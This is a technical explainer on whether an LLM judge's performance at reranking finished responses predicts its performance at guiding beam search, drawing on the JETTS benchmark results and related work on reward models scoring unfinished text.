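# Whether reranking performance predicts beam-search performance for reward models and LLM judges

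## How reranking and beam search use an evaluator

A large language model that writes with some randomness seldom gives the same response twice, and its responses vary in quality. For example, one attempt at a mathematics problem may be right and the next wrong. Test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation when answering, often exploits this variation. One model, the generator, writes several candidate responses. A second model, the evaluator, scores or compares them, and the user receives the one it rates highest.

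In reranking, which many papers call best-of-N, an evaluator chooses among finished responses. In beam search, it chooses among unfinished responses, and the generator continues only the most promising of these.

Testing candidate evaluators in beam search takes about ten times as many evaluator calls as testing them in reranking, so a team choosing one for beam search may want to run only the reranking test and pick the winner. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) advised practitioners to do this, except for work "specifically on process-based judging", meaning the assessment of a response's individual steps. The paper introduced JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling), a Salesforce AI Research benchmark that includes both tasks, and reported that performance on the two was correlated. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on how much reranking and beam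 search have in common.

### Types of evaluator

A judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. It reads a problem and two responses, may write a paragraph of reasoning, and then chooses A or B. Developers usually make a judge by fine-tuning a general-purpose model. The JETTS researchers built the SFR-Judge family from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 12 billion. SFR-Judge models explain their verdicts, while the Skywork-Critic judges, also fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, give only their choice.

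An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a finished response and returns only a single number. A process reward model (PRM) returns a number for each step, so it can flag the third line of a solution as wrong even if the first two are sound. The PRM in JETTS is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that specialises in mathematics.

Judges are the most adaptable of these evaluators because their task can be changed with just a new prompt. This let Zhou and colleagues test the same judges in both reranking and beam search. They used their ORMs only for reranking and their PRM only for beam search, so the correlation that supports their advice is based only on judges.

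### Reranking

The procedure takes N finished responses and returns one:

1. The generator writes N responses to the same problem.
2. The evaluator scores or compares them.
3. The procedure returns the response that ranks highest.

JETTS sets N to ten. One of the ten is the greedy response, for which the generator takes the most probable next token (a word or a fragment of one) at each step. The generator samples the other nine at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.95, which cuts off the least likely tokens. The greedy response is often better than a typical sampled one, so an evaluator is useful only if it can find a response better than the greedy one.

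### Beam search

Beam search requires responses to be divided into steps. JETTS treats each line as one step, because generators tend to put each stage of a mathematical solution on its own line and a line of code is a natural unit of a program. Instruction-following tasks have no such natural division, so JETTS runs beam search only on mathematics and code.

An unfinished response, from its start up to some step, is a prefix. An (N,M)-beam search handles prefixes as follows:

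1. The generator samples N first steps.
2. The evaluator ranks the N prefixes, and the procedure keeps the top N/M.
3. The generator extends each surviving prefix in M different ways, which brings the number back to N.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every surviving response is finished. A final ranking then selects one.

JETTS uses (10,2)-beam search. The generator writes ten opening lines, the evaluator ranks them, and the search keeps the top five. The generator then writes two second lines for each of the five, one greedy and one sampled, so the evaluator ranks ten two-line prefixes in the next round. Finished responses are not extended, so the pool can fall below ten. The benchmark limits the search to ten steps.

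Zhou and colleagues use "beam width" for M, the number of extensions generated from each surviving candidate, which is two here. In older work on text generation, the term usually means the number of candidates that survive each round, which would be five here. Traditional beam search also ranks candidates by the generator's own probabilities, whereas this version uses a separate evaluator.

None of the judges in JETTS was designed for unfinished text. JETTS therefore adds a note to the prompt telling the judge that the response may be incomplete and asking it to consider whether the part so far is correct and likely to lead to a correct solution. JETTS also tests a variant with lookahead, in which the generator greedily completes every prefix and the judge compares the completed responses without the note. The search then continues from the prefixes that produced the best completions. Lookahead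 gives the judge the kind of text it was trained on, but it requires much more generation.

### How a judge ranks ten candidates

Reranking and beam search both require a ranking of candidates. An ORM or PRM gives numerical scores, which can be sorted directly, but a judge needs a protocol for producing a ranking. No judge in JETTS could rank ten responses in a single call, so the paper used two indirect methods.

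Under the pairwise protocol, the judge compares the candidates two at a time in a round-robin tournament. Judges are prone to positional bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second) in the prompt. JETTS controls for this by running every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. A response that wins both runs earns one point and its opponent earns none. If the verdict changes with the order, the comparison counts as a tie and each response earns half a point. The response with the most points wins, and ties for the most points are broken at random.

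Suppose a judge compares three responses, A, B and C. A and C each beat B in both orders, but when the judge compares A with C, it picks whichever comes first. A and C then have 1.5 points each, B has none, and the choice between A and C is random. A judge that always chose the first response would give all ten candidates 4.5 points, so its selection would be entirely random. Order-swapping therefore turns positional bias into random choice, which is still a poor result but not a systematic one.

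Under the single-rating protocol, the judge gives each response its own score, a whole number from 1 to 5. JETTS tries two prompts, one that asks for a rating on the scale and one that has the judge add a point for each of five criteria the response meets. This protocol takes much less compute, but a five-point scale cannot give ten responses distinct scores, and the judges in JETTS often gave top marks to a large share of them. JETTS reports a range of results to account for these ties. If three responses share the highest score and two of them are correct, the problem counts as 0 in the worst case, 2/3 on average and 1 in the best case.

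Ties are at least as harmful in beam search. If eight of ten prefixes receive a 4, the ratings can't determine which five to keep. The pairwise protocol also gave better reranking results on nearly every dataset, so Zhou and colleagues used it in all their beam-search experiments except those with Themis 8B, a judge that can only rate responses one at a time.

### Normalized helpfulness

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of an evaluator, because it depends mostly on the generator. A strong generator scores well whichever of its responses the evaluator selects. JETTS instead measures how much of the available improvement an evaluator delivers, and calls the result normalized helpfulness:

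h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Here p_judge is the average score of the responses that the evaluator selects, p_greedy is the average score of the greedy responses, and p_oracle is the score under perfect selection, which picks a correct response whenever the candidates include one. A value of 1 means that the evaluator's selections score as well as perfect selection. A value of 0 means that they score the same as greedy responses, which require no evaluator, and a negative value means that they score worse.

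A case from the JETTS results shows the arithmetic. GSM8k is a set of grade-school word problems, of which the benchmark uses 1,319. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, the greedy responses are correct on 85.67% of them. Perfect selection among the ten responses would reach 96.44%. SFR-Judge 70B, under the pairwise protocol, reaches 93.71%. So:

h = (93.71 − 85.67) / (96.44 − 85.67) = 8.04 / 10.77 = 0.747

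Perfect selection would add 142 correct answers to the greedy total, and the judge added a net 106. Random selection among the ten responses gives 82.08% accuracy (h = −0.333), because the sampled responses are worse on average than the greedy one. Taking the most common final answer among the ten, without an evaluator, gives 90.83% (h = 0.479) and so achieves well over half of the judge's gain.

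For a fixed dataset and generator, h ranks evaluators in the same order as raw accuracy, since it only shifts and rescales accuracy. JETTS gives each judge an overall score by averaging h over datasets and generators, so noisier values of h count as much as steadier ones. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the generator, for example, the greedy responses already solve 95.68% of GSM8k, and perfect selection reaches 97.88%. The gap is only 29 problems, so a single problem changes h by about 0.034, compared with 0.007 for Llama 8B.

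Comparing h between reranking and beam search requires even more care, because the oracle is different. In reranking it chooses from ten responses, while in beam search it can choose any finished branch of the search tree, of which Zhou and colleagues counted 945 for mathematics. On the hardest level of MATH, the part of this set of competition problems that JETTS uses, perfect selection with Llama 8B as the generator scores 53.47% in reranking and 93.28% in beam search. SFR-Judge 70B improves on the greedy baseline by similar amounts, 12.0 points in reranking and 10.3 points in beam search without lookahead, but its h is 0.417 in reranking and 0.148 in beam search.

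The researchers think the beam-search oracle for mathematics is probably a severe overestimate, because the grading covers only the final answer and a faulty solution can still end in the right number. A lower h in beam search than in reranking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is worse at beam search. A team choosing among judges would learn more from checking whether the same judges do best in both tasks.

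### What a test costs

Ten responses form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The pairwise protocol judges each pair in both orders, so it takes 90 judge calls per problem. Beam search repeats that ranking at every step, so a ten-step search takes up to about 900 calls. The number is often lower because many solutions end early and finished responses leave fewer candidates to extend.

| Evaluator calls for one problem | Reranking ten responses | Ten-step (10,2)-beam search |
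|---|---|---|
| Pairwise protocol, both orders | 90 | up to about 900 |
| Single ratings | 10 | up to about 100 |

The six mathematics and code datasets in JETTS contain 4,595 problems, and six generators answer each one. Testing one judge on all of them takes about 2.5 million calls for pairwise reranking and up to nearly 25 million for beam search. Calls on short prefixes take less compute than calls on full responses, which narrows the difference somewhat unless beam search uses lookahead. A larger pool would also widen the gap between pairwise comparison and single rating, since twenty candidates need 380 pairwise calls but only 20 single ratings.

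Reranking also requires less generation when a team tests several judges. The generator writes ten responses once, and the team can store them and give the same set to every judge. In a live beam search, the generator writes about as much text as it would for ten full responses (ten new lines in each of ten rounds), but what it writes depends on which prefixes the judge ranked highest, so each new judge needs a new search. The rounds also have to run one after another, because the generator cannot extend a prefix before the judge has ranked it, whereas all 90 judge calls in reranking can run at the same time.

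JETTS avoids repeated generation by preparing every branch in advance. Its public code repository, *jetts benchmark*, describes the beam-search data as fully expanded trees, one per problem, and a judge chooses a path through each tree. Anyone testing a new judge on the benchmark's own generators and datasets therefore only has to run the judge, but the trees don't help a team with a different generator. Expanding a (10,2) tree to a depth of ten steps could require generating up to 10,230 steps, compared with 100 for a single live search, so building such trees makes sense only if many judges will use them.

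### Where the two tasks differ

A reranking test takes less work than a beam-search test, which makes it an attractive proxy, but it leaves out three features of beam search.

One difference between reranking and beam search is the evaluator's input. In reranking, the evaluator scores a finished response and can assess whether the answer and the reasoning behind it are right. In beam search, it scores a prefix, which usually contains no answer, so it has to estimate the prefix's value, the probability that the generator reaches a correct answer if it continues from there. An evaluator may be good at recognising correct solutions but bad at estimating that probability. Lookahead narrows this difference by supplying an ending, though only one of the many that the generator might have written.

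Beam search also makes more selections than reranking. Reranking chooses one response from ten. A ten-step (10,2)-search discards half the candidates in each of nine rounds, then makes a final choice. Each of those rounds is more forgiving than reranking because a good prefix only has to rank in the top five, but it has to do so in all nine.

Finally, the evaluator's choices in beam search determine which candidates it scores later. When it rejects a prefix, the search loses every response that would have begun with that prefix, and the generator extends only the prefixes that were kept. In a reranking test, the ten responses are fixed in advance, so an error about one leaves the others unchanged and any two judges score the same set. In beam search, two judges that disagree about the ten candidates for the first line may be ranking largely different candidates from the second line onwards.

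## What the JETTS benchmark measured and recommended

Zhou and colleagues presented JETTS at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Their main question was whether judges could take over the role of reward models in test-time scaling, and the advice to use reranking as a proxy for beam search takes up one paragraph of the paper. The advice rests on results for ten judges in both tasks. (A third task, in which the generator revises its response after reading a judge's critique, plays no part in it.)

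### Judges, generators and datasets

The ten judges come from six families. Besides the three SFR-Judge and two Skywork-Critic models, JETTS includes OffsetBias 8B, trained on data that target common judge biases such as a preference for long responses. Two Prometheus 2 models (7B and 8x7B) were trained on synthetic data from GPT-4, and Self-Taught Evaluator 70B was trained on its own judgments, which its developers had sorted into correct and incorrect ones. The tenth judge, Themis 8B, is the one that can only give single ratings. Six of the ten have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and three have 70 billion.

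Eight generators, with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters, produced the responses. Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (32B and 72B) were used in every domain. To cover models of different strengths, the benchmark added two specialised generators of about 7B each for mathematics and two for code. Each pair had an older model from DeepSeek and a newer one from Qwen.

| Domain | Datasets (number of problems) | Generators | Tasks |
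|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8k (1,319), MATH level 5 (1,324), CHAMP (270) | 6 | Reranking and beam search |
| Code | HumanEval+ (164), MBPP+ (378), BigCodeBench (1,140) | 6 | Reranking and beam search |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval (805), IFEval (541) | 4 | Reranking only |

Software checks the final answers in GSM8k and MATH, GPT-4o grades the answers in CHAMP, and test cases are used to check whether code is correct. For IFEval, a program checks whether a response follows its instructions. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the response to one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. When a language model did the grading, Zhou and colleagues graded every response once and stored the results, so that chance variation in the grading could not favour one judge over another.

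A judge's overall score is an average over 44 pairs of a dataset and a generator in reranking, and over 36 in beam search.

### The leaderboard

The table lists the judges in order of their reranking scores. Greedy responses would score 0 in both columns.

| Evaluator | Reranking | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 |
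| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.083 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 |
| Best ORM | 0.113 | not tested |
| Best PRM | not tested | 0.195 |
| Random selection | −0.193 | −0.139 |

Every judge does better than random selection in both tasks, but four judges in reranking and three in beam search have negative scores, which means they did worse on average than the greedy response. The three 70B judges have the highest scores in both tasks.

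The two numbers in each row are not directly comparable because the columns use different oracles and cover different datasets. Only the reranking column includes instruction following, where judges tend to do best. Without it, SFR-Judge 8B's reranking score falls from 0.035 to 0.007.

The leaderboard also lists each judge's best result among the protocols it supports. For the 70B judges, the beam-search score comes from the protocol with lookahead, so it measures how well they guide a search when they see completed responses. SFR-Judge 70B averages only about 0.08 when it ranks the prefixes without lookahead.

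### The effect of judge size

The clearest similarity between the two tasks concerns the size of the judge relative to the generator. For each domain, Zhou and colleagues fitted a line relating helpfulness to the ratio of the judge's parameter count to the generator's.

In mathematics, helpfulness rises with the ratio of judge size to generator size, and the effect is statistically significant in both reranking and beam search. Helpfulness is generally negative at low ratios, and the average judge makes results worse at about 0.1, as with an 8B judge and a 70B generator. Small judges therefore cannot be relied on to improve the mathematics of much larger generators in either procedure.

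In code, the ratio has no significant effect on either task, and the fitted line is below zero throughout. Large judges can still be better at code than small ones, because the ratio depends on the generator as well as the judge. It is about 1 for an 8B judge with an 8B generator and also for a 70B judge with a 70B generator. Averaged over the same 18 pairs, the reranking results for code are −0.02 for Skywork-Critic 8B and 0.15 for the 70B version. The corresponding figures for SFR-Judge are −0.12 and 0.04. In beam search on code, too, only large judges have positive averages, and only Skywork-Critic 70B's is significantly above zero.

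Instruction following is the exception to the rule about small judges, although JETTS can show this only for reranking. When SFR-Judge 8B chooses among Qwen 2.5 72B's responses, the win rate on AlpacaEval rises from 52.0% to 62.2%. Much of the good performance in this domain comes from AlpacaEval, which scores responses by GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. On IFEval, which checks responses programmatically, judges did not improve on the greedy responses on average under any protocol.

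These findings give some support to using reranking as a proxy for beam search. A team that ran only the reranking test would correctly conclude that an 8B judge is a poor choice for guiding a 70B generator on math problems. But teams seldom need a benchmark to know that a judge nearly ten times larger is likely to be better, and the size trend doesn't help them choose between two judges of the same size.

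### Judges compared with reward models

Judges are competitive with ORMs in reranking. Skywork-Critic 70B and SFR-Judge 70B both score higher than the best ORM on the leaderboard, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model that scores 0.113. But no judge smaller than 70B comes close to that score.

Skywork allows a fairer comparison because it trained an 8B reward model and an 8B judge from the same version of Llama on the same dataset. Averaged over the 44 pairs, the reward model scores 0.094 in reranking and the judge 0.039. The reward model also needs far fewer calls. The description of judges as "competitive" with ORMs in the paper's abstract is therefore true mainly of judges much larger than the ORMs.

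In beam search on mathematics, the judges perform much worse than the 7B PRM. On the hardest level of MATH, with Llama 8B as the generator, greedy responses are correct on 23.9% of problems. Beam search without lookahead solves 22.1% to 34.1%, depending on which of the ten judges is used, and 42.6% with the PRM. Over all 18 mathematics pairs, the PRM averages about 0.28 without lookahead, and SFR-Judge 70B, the strongest judge in this domain, averages about 0.12. Lookahead raises SFR-Judge 70B to about 0.24, still below the PRM's average without it.

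Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging a process is too far from what small judges saw in training. That is plausible, but the PRM also has two advantages over the judges, training in scoring steps and training in mathematics. JETTS has no mathematical ORM and no general-purpose PRM, so its results cannot fully separate the effects of the two. However, the PRM is also better than most judges of similar size on code, despite its mathematical training, so knowing the subject doesn't fully explain its advantage.

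The main limitation of JETTS as evidence on whether reranking predicts beam-search performance is that it gives no reranking score for the PRM. The PRM's lead in beam search would be further evidence that it does if the PRM also reranked finished responses better than every judge, but a striking counterexample if it reranked them badly.

### Beam search compared with reranking

In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that judges struggled to achieve more in beam search than in reranking, even though they could intervene at every step and beam search used far more judge calls. SFR-Judge 70B averages 0.25 in reranking on the mathematics datasets and 0.12 in beam search without lookahead.

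Part of that drop comes from the inflated beam-search oracle, but raw accuracy also falls. SFR-Judge 70B produces more correct answers by reranking than by beam search without lookahead in 14 of the 18 mathematics pairs, although beam search with lookahead beats reranking in 15. The drop is smaller for judges that rerank badly, since their scores start low. OffsetBias 8B averages about −0.02 in reranking on mathematics and 0.02 in beam search.

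If every judge's score fell by the same amount from reranking to beam search, the best judge in reranking would still be the best in beam search. But the drop differs between SFR-Judge 70B and OffsetBias 8B, and the more it varies across judges, the less reliably reranking predicts their order in beam search.

### The correlation between the two tasks

The main evidence for using reranking performance as a proxy for beam-search performance is a scatter plot of the two. Each point represents one judge on one dataset with one generator, so a judge can contribute up to 36 points. On GSM8k with Llama 8B, for example, SFR-Judge 70B has a normalized helpfulness of 0.747 in reranking and 0.405 in beam search without lookahead. A second plot compares each judge's beam-search performance with and without lookahead in the same way.

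Zhou and colleagues describe the correlation between reranking and beam-search performance as high in both plots but don't quantify it in their discussion. Calculated from their results tables, the correlation for SFR-Judge 70B over the 36 pairs is about 0.54 without lookahead (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), which leaves roughly 70% of the variation in the judge's beam-search scores unexplained. With lookahead, when the judge sees finished text in both tasks, the correlation is about 0.77.

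A correlation of this kind also shows only that a judge tends to help beam search on the same datasets, and with the same generators, where it helps reranking, which is different from what a team needs to know when choosing a judge. Some of this pattern has little to do with the judge. For example, in the reranking data for HumanEval+ with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B as the generator, the greedy responses solve 86.6% of the problems and a randomly chosen response solves 81.5%, so a judge has much to lose and little to gain by departing from the greedy response. All ten judges have negative helpfulness there, both in reranking and in beam search without lookahead.

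Judges can improve on the generator's answers much more easily on GSM8k with the older DeepSeek-Math 7B. Most of them beat the greedy responses in both reranking and beam search, some by a wide margin. A plot that combines points from these two settings will slope upwards even if reranking doesn't show which judges are better at beam search. To test whether it does, a team has to compare judges on the same dataset and generator, and check whether those that do best in reranking also do best in beam search.

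Zhou and colleagues propose that reranking and beam-search performance correlate because both depend on the same "fundamental judging capability". On this view, a judge that can tell a sound solution from an unsound one can do so whether or not the solution is finished. The 70B judges fit this account well, since they lead in both tasks, but the PRM fits it less well. The researchers also suggest that small judges fail at beam search because process judgment is too unlike their training. If so, beam search must require something that a test on finished responses does not measure.

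Both explanations can be true if general ability accounts for most of the difference between weak and strong judges, while familiarity with unfinished text matters more among judges of similar ability. Reranking would then be a reasonable way to discard weak judges but a much less reliable way to choose among the rest.

### The recommendation and its exception

JETTS recommends using reranking as a proxy when evaluating future judge models. This advice does not cover ORMs or PRMs, neither of which JETTS tested in both tasks.

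The exception for process-based judging is harder to apply because the paper doesn't define the term further. The researchers probably meant it to cover only developers who train or prompt a judge to assess individual steps. Such a judge might get much better at ranking prefixes but no better at ranking finished responses, and a reranking test wouldn't show the improvement. The exception could also be read to cover anyone who uses a judge in beam search without lookahead, because ranking prefixes is a form of process-based judging, but that reading would leave almost nothing of the recommendation.

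Even on the narrow reading, the advice does not apply when a shortlist includes an evaluator that specialises in judging steps. This matters because a team that plans to guide generation step by step has good reason to look for such evaluators, and the JETTS results for mathematics suggest that it should.

### The comparison with RewardBench

Testing an evaluator on RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models and judges, takes less compute than reranking. RewardBench presents pairs of responses and measures how often an evaluator prefers the better one. Zhou and colleagues found that their judges' results on RewardBench and JETTS were generally correlated.

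The JETTS paper also found that RewardBench understates the difference between small and large judges. Skywork-Critic 8B is only about 4 percentage points less accurate than Skywork-Critic 70B on RewardBench, but in JETTS reranking the 8B judge scores 0.039 and the 70B judge 0.177, so the smaller judge provides less than a quarter of the larger one's improvement over the greedy baseline. A team with only the RewardBench figures would sensibly choose the 8B judge, because it ran on a single GPU in the JETTS experiments while the 70B judges needed eight.

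The researchers attribute the difference partly to the source of the responses. RewardBench pairs responses from different generators. These responses often differ in formatting and style, and a judge can sometimes use those differences to pick the better one without assessing its content. In JETTS, all the candidates for a problem come from the same generator and tend to look alike, so the judge has to rely more on whether they are correct. Beam search also draws its candidates from a single generator, so in this respect it is closer to reranking than to RewardBench.

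Judges that score well on RewardBench generally score well on JETTS too, but RewardBench scores can be misleading when choosing between two particular judges. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a reason not to rely on RewardBench when choosing a judge for test-time scaling. The same caution applies to their own use of reranking performance to predict beam-search performance, because the evidence for it is also a general correlation.

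## Judging unfinished responses

Until the last rounds of a beam search, the judge mostly scores unfinished responses. A reranking test includes only finished responses, so it gives no direct evidence of how well a judge scores unfinished ones.

### Correctness, style and value

When an evaluator scores a prefix, its score could reflect whether every step so far is correct. It could reflect how well the prefix reads, for example whether it is clear and neatly laid out. Or it could reflect the prefix's value, which is what beam search needs:

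V(prefix) = P(correct final answer | prefix, generator)

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the correct answer is 266. One prefix starts to list them as 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29. The list is correct and tidy so far, but the generator would have to add 258 more numbers without a mistake. A second prefix restates the problem twice and then proposes, in a clumsy sentence, to count the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 and correct for the overlaps, which takes only a few divisions. If the generator completed each prefix 100 times, it might reach 266 in 20 completions of the first and 60 of the second, so their values would be 0.2 and 0.6.

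Neither prefix contains an error, so checking for correctness doesn't show which is better. A judge that prefers good style would keep the list, which is a third as likely as the other prefix to lead to the right answer.

Value also depends on the generator. A stronger generator might use the pattern of eight numbers in every block of 30 to finish in two lines, and the value of the same list might then be 0.9. An evaluator that is given only the problem and the prefix has no information about which generator will continue it, so it can at best estimate the value for a typical generator.

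Correctness and value are still related, since an error usually makes a correct answer less likely. An evaluator that spots errors will therefore discard many bad prefixes. But it has little to check in the first rounds of a search, when many prefixes contain only a restatement of the problem or the name of a method.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by the best response that could follow from it, rather than by its value. By that measure, the list and the clumsy prefix are equally good, because a correct solution can follow from either. The measure would suit a search that could reliably find the best continuation, but a search that tries only two extensions of each prefix will often miss it.

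### What evaluators learn in training

Developers commonly train an ORM on pairs of finished responses, using data on which response people preferred. Training minimises a quantity known as the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. For problems with a definite answer, developers can instead train the model to predict whether a response is correct. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the probability that the response is correct, given the problem. Both methods train the model on whole responses.

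| Evaluator | Training examples | What the score of a prefix should mean |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | Finished responses | Undefined |
| Most judges | Finished responses, with verdicts | Undefined |
| PRM trained on step labels | Steps marked right or wrong | Whether the prefix is correct so far |
| PRM trained on estimated success | Prefixes, with the share of completions that succeed | The value of the prefix for one generator |

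PRMs therefore measure different things depending on how they were trained. A PRM trained on step labels should give the list and the clumsy prefix similar scores, because neither contains a mistake. A PRM trained on estimated success could learn to prefer the clumsy prefix, but its estimates would apply to the generator that wrote the completions.

That restriction makes it more work to switch generators. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that controlled decoding, which trains a prefix scorer on a generator's own completions, needs new completions and retraining for each new generator. A suitable target also doesn't guarantee good results. In their tests, controlled decoding did no better than guidance from an ordinary reward model, and on one task it did much worse. PRMs can also become less reliable as a search gets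 deeper.

### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of finished responses, so two reward models that give every finished response the same score have the same loss, even if they score prefixes differently. Rashid and colleagues use this to prove that a reward model trained only on finished responses can give a prefix any score.

Their example is a model that adds nothing to the score until the last token of a response, then adds the full amount. It would be a perfect reranker if its final scores were right, but in beam search all unfinished candidates would tie, so the search would choose among them at random.

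The same reasoning applies to judges whose training data contain only finished responses. However, the proof shows only that bad prefix scores are possible. A real reward model scores prefixes and finished responses with the same network, so what it learns about finished responses may well carry over to prefixes.

Rashid and colleagues tested this with ARGS, an earlier method that uses a full-response reward model to help choose each token. They compared it with a version whose reward model they had also trained on prefixes. They gave each prefix the label of its full response, so the beginning of a preferred response counted as better than the beginning of a rejected one. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores would reflect how likely one is to lead to the preferred response. This is close to value, but it describes the responses in the training data, not those of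 the current generator.

The table shows the average reward on 100 prompts from each of three tasks, as scored by a separate reward model. Both guided methods take the highest-scoring token at each step.

| Task | Unguided sampling | ARGS | Guidance after prefix training | Reranking ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.17 |
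| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

Prefix training clearly improved results on summaries, improved them slightly on UltraFeedback and did not improve them on dialogue. ARGS, whose reward model was trained only on finished responses, still scored higher than unguided sampling on all three tasks, so its prefix scores were at least somewhat useful.

Reranking scored higher still, by more than a point on dialogue and UltraFeedback. The difference remained after prefix training, so unfamiliar prefixes can't explain all of it. Reranking also had ten complete responses to choose from, while each guided method wrote only one. ARGS makes a choice at every token, so its reward model has to score text that stops mid-sentence, which beam search by line seldom requires.

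### Evidence that ordinary reward models can score prefixes

A reward model's accuracy on a prefix may depend heavily on where the prefix stops. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* that ordinary reward models remain accurate on unfinished text as long as it ends at a natural boundary. Their method, CARDS, finds these boundaries from the generator's uncertainty about the next token, which tends to be low within a phrase or sentence and to jump when a new one begins. The generator writes one segment at a time, and CARDS uses the reward model's score to decide whether to keep the segment or try again.

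The main evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preferences. Li and colleagues cut responses into segments and checked how often a reward model gave the prefix of the better response the higher score. The model was nearly as accurate on these prefixes as on full responses, and more accurate than on prefixes made of fixed-length segments. A prefix's score also correlated strongly with the full response's score, and the correlation was stronger for longer prefixes. The researchers conclude that a reward model's score at these segment boundaries approximates the prefix's value, which they define as the average reward over the generator's possible continuations.

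CARDS also scored higher than reranking when GPT-4 rated the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator, the average scores were 6.28 and 5.80 out of 10, and with Mistral 7B they were 7.65 and 7.45. In dialogue, then, a full-response reward model can guide generation at least as well as it reranks.

This evidence doesn't fully support the claim about value, because the correlation compares two scores from the same reward model. A bias that affects both scores will raise the correlation. For instance, a model that overrates confident writing will overrate both a confident opening and the full response that contains it. The full response also includes the prefix, so some agreement is inevitable. A direct test would generate many continuations of each prefix and compare their average quality with the prefix's score.

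Dialogue also makes unfinished responses easier to judge. A polite and relevant opening already has some of the qualities people want in the whole reply, and a harmful reply can often be recognised early. In mathematics, most of the credit depends on a final answer that the prefix doesn't contain. The early evidence in dialogue may be why prefix training made no difference to Rashid and colleagues' dialogue result, which also came from the HH data.

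Natural boundaries alone don't seem to be enough in mathematics. When Li and colleagues ended each segment at a full stop, the responses were about as good, but the method took more computation. Most prefixes in JETTS also end at reasonable places, because the lines it uses as steps are usually complete units, but its judges still struggled to guide mathematical solutions without lookahead. An ORM might have done better, but JETTS did not test ORMs on prefixes.

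Xu and colleagues provide some evidence from mathematics, though with a PRM. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM to choose among four finished solutions to each problem, based on its score for the last step it read. This raised average accuracy over four datasets from 64.4% to 66.2%. When they removed the second half of each solution before scoring, accuracy was only about 65.0%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain disappeared. The differences are small, and even a perfect estimator of value would lose some accuracy, because the first half of a solution seldom determines whether the answer will be right. But the result shows that much of a reranker's gain can depend on text that hasn't been written yet in the early rounds of a beam search.

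The same study found that removing the question changed the PRM's scores less than removing steps from the solution did. The researchers conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is consistent with itself. Such an evaluator would be unlikely to give the list in the example above a low score, because the list is consistent.

### The instructions for JETTS judges

Unlike an ORM, a judge can take instructions about unfinished text. Zhou and colleagues added a note to the prompt asking for a verdict on the unfinished text "focusing on its correctness and promise of leading to a correct final solution".

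This combines correctness so far with value and doesn't specify which should count for more. A judge could reasonably choose either the list or the clumsy prefix. The prompt doesn't name the generator, so the judge has to estimate what an unidentified generator could do with each prefix. The standard SFR-Judge prompt also describes the two responses as the work of different chatbots, although in JETTS both come from the same one.

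The rest of that prompt is also poorly suited to unfinished text. It includes the rule that a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction requires. Every prefix of a mathematical solution contains less, and a longer one may look better because it is nearer to an answer. The judge must also choose A or B, even when both prefixes are correct and equally promising. Running each comparison in both orders can turn some of these forced choices into ties, but it won't remove a consistent preference for the longer or neater prefix.

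Zhou and colleagues thought the note might work because many judges learn to follow varied evaluation criteria. SFR-Judge, Prometheus 2 and Themis do, but Skywork-Critic, OffsetBias and Self-Taught Evaluator were trained with a fixed prompt, so both the added note and the unfinished text were unfamiliar to them. The poor results without lookahead therefore apply to judges given this prompt. A clearer prompt, or training in assessing steps, might improve them.

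### What lookahead reveals

Lookahead can show how much of a judge's difficulty comes from prefixes, because the judge scores finished responses while the search still selects repeatedly. A large gain from lookahead suggests that the judge had serious trouble with unfinished text. If a judge does badly with and without lookahead, the cause is more likely its general ability or the repeated selection.

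In mathematics, lookahead helped the PRM and seven of the ten judges, and slightly hurt the other three. In some cases, helpfulness doubled or tripled. In code, lookahead helped five judges and hurt the PRM and the other five, but the effects were much smaller. Zhou and colleagues call the benefit of lookahead inconclusive.

The following averages are for the hardest level of MATH, over all six generators.

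| Evaluator | Helpfulness without lookahead | Helpfulness with lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.25 | 0.34 |

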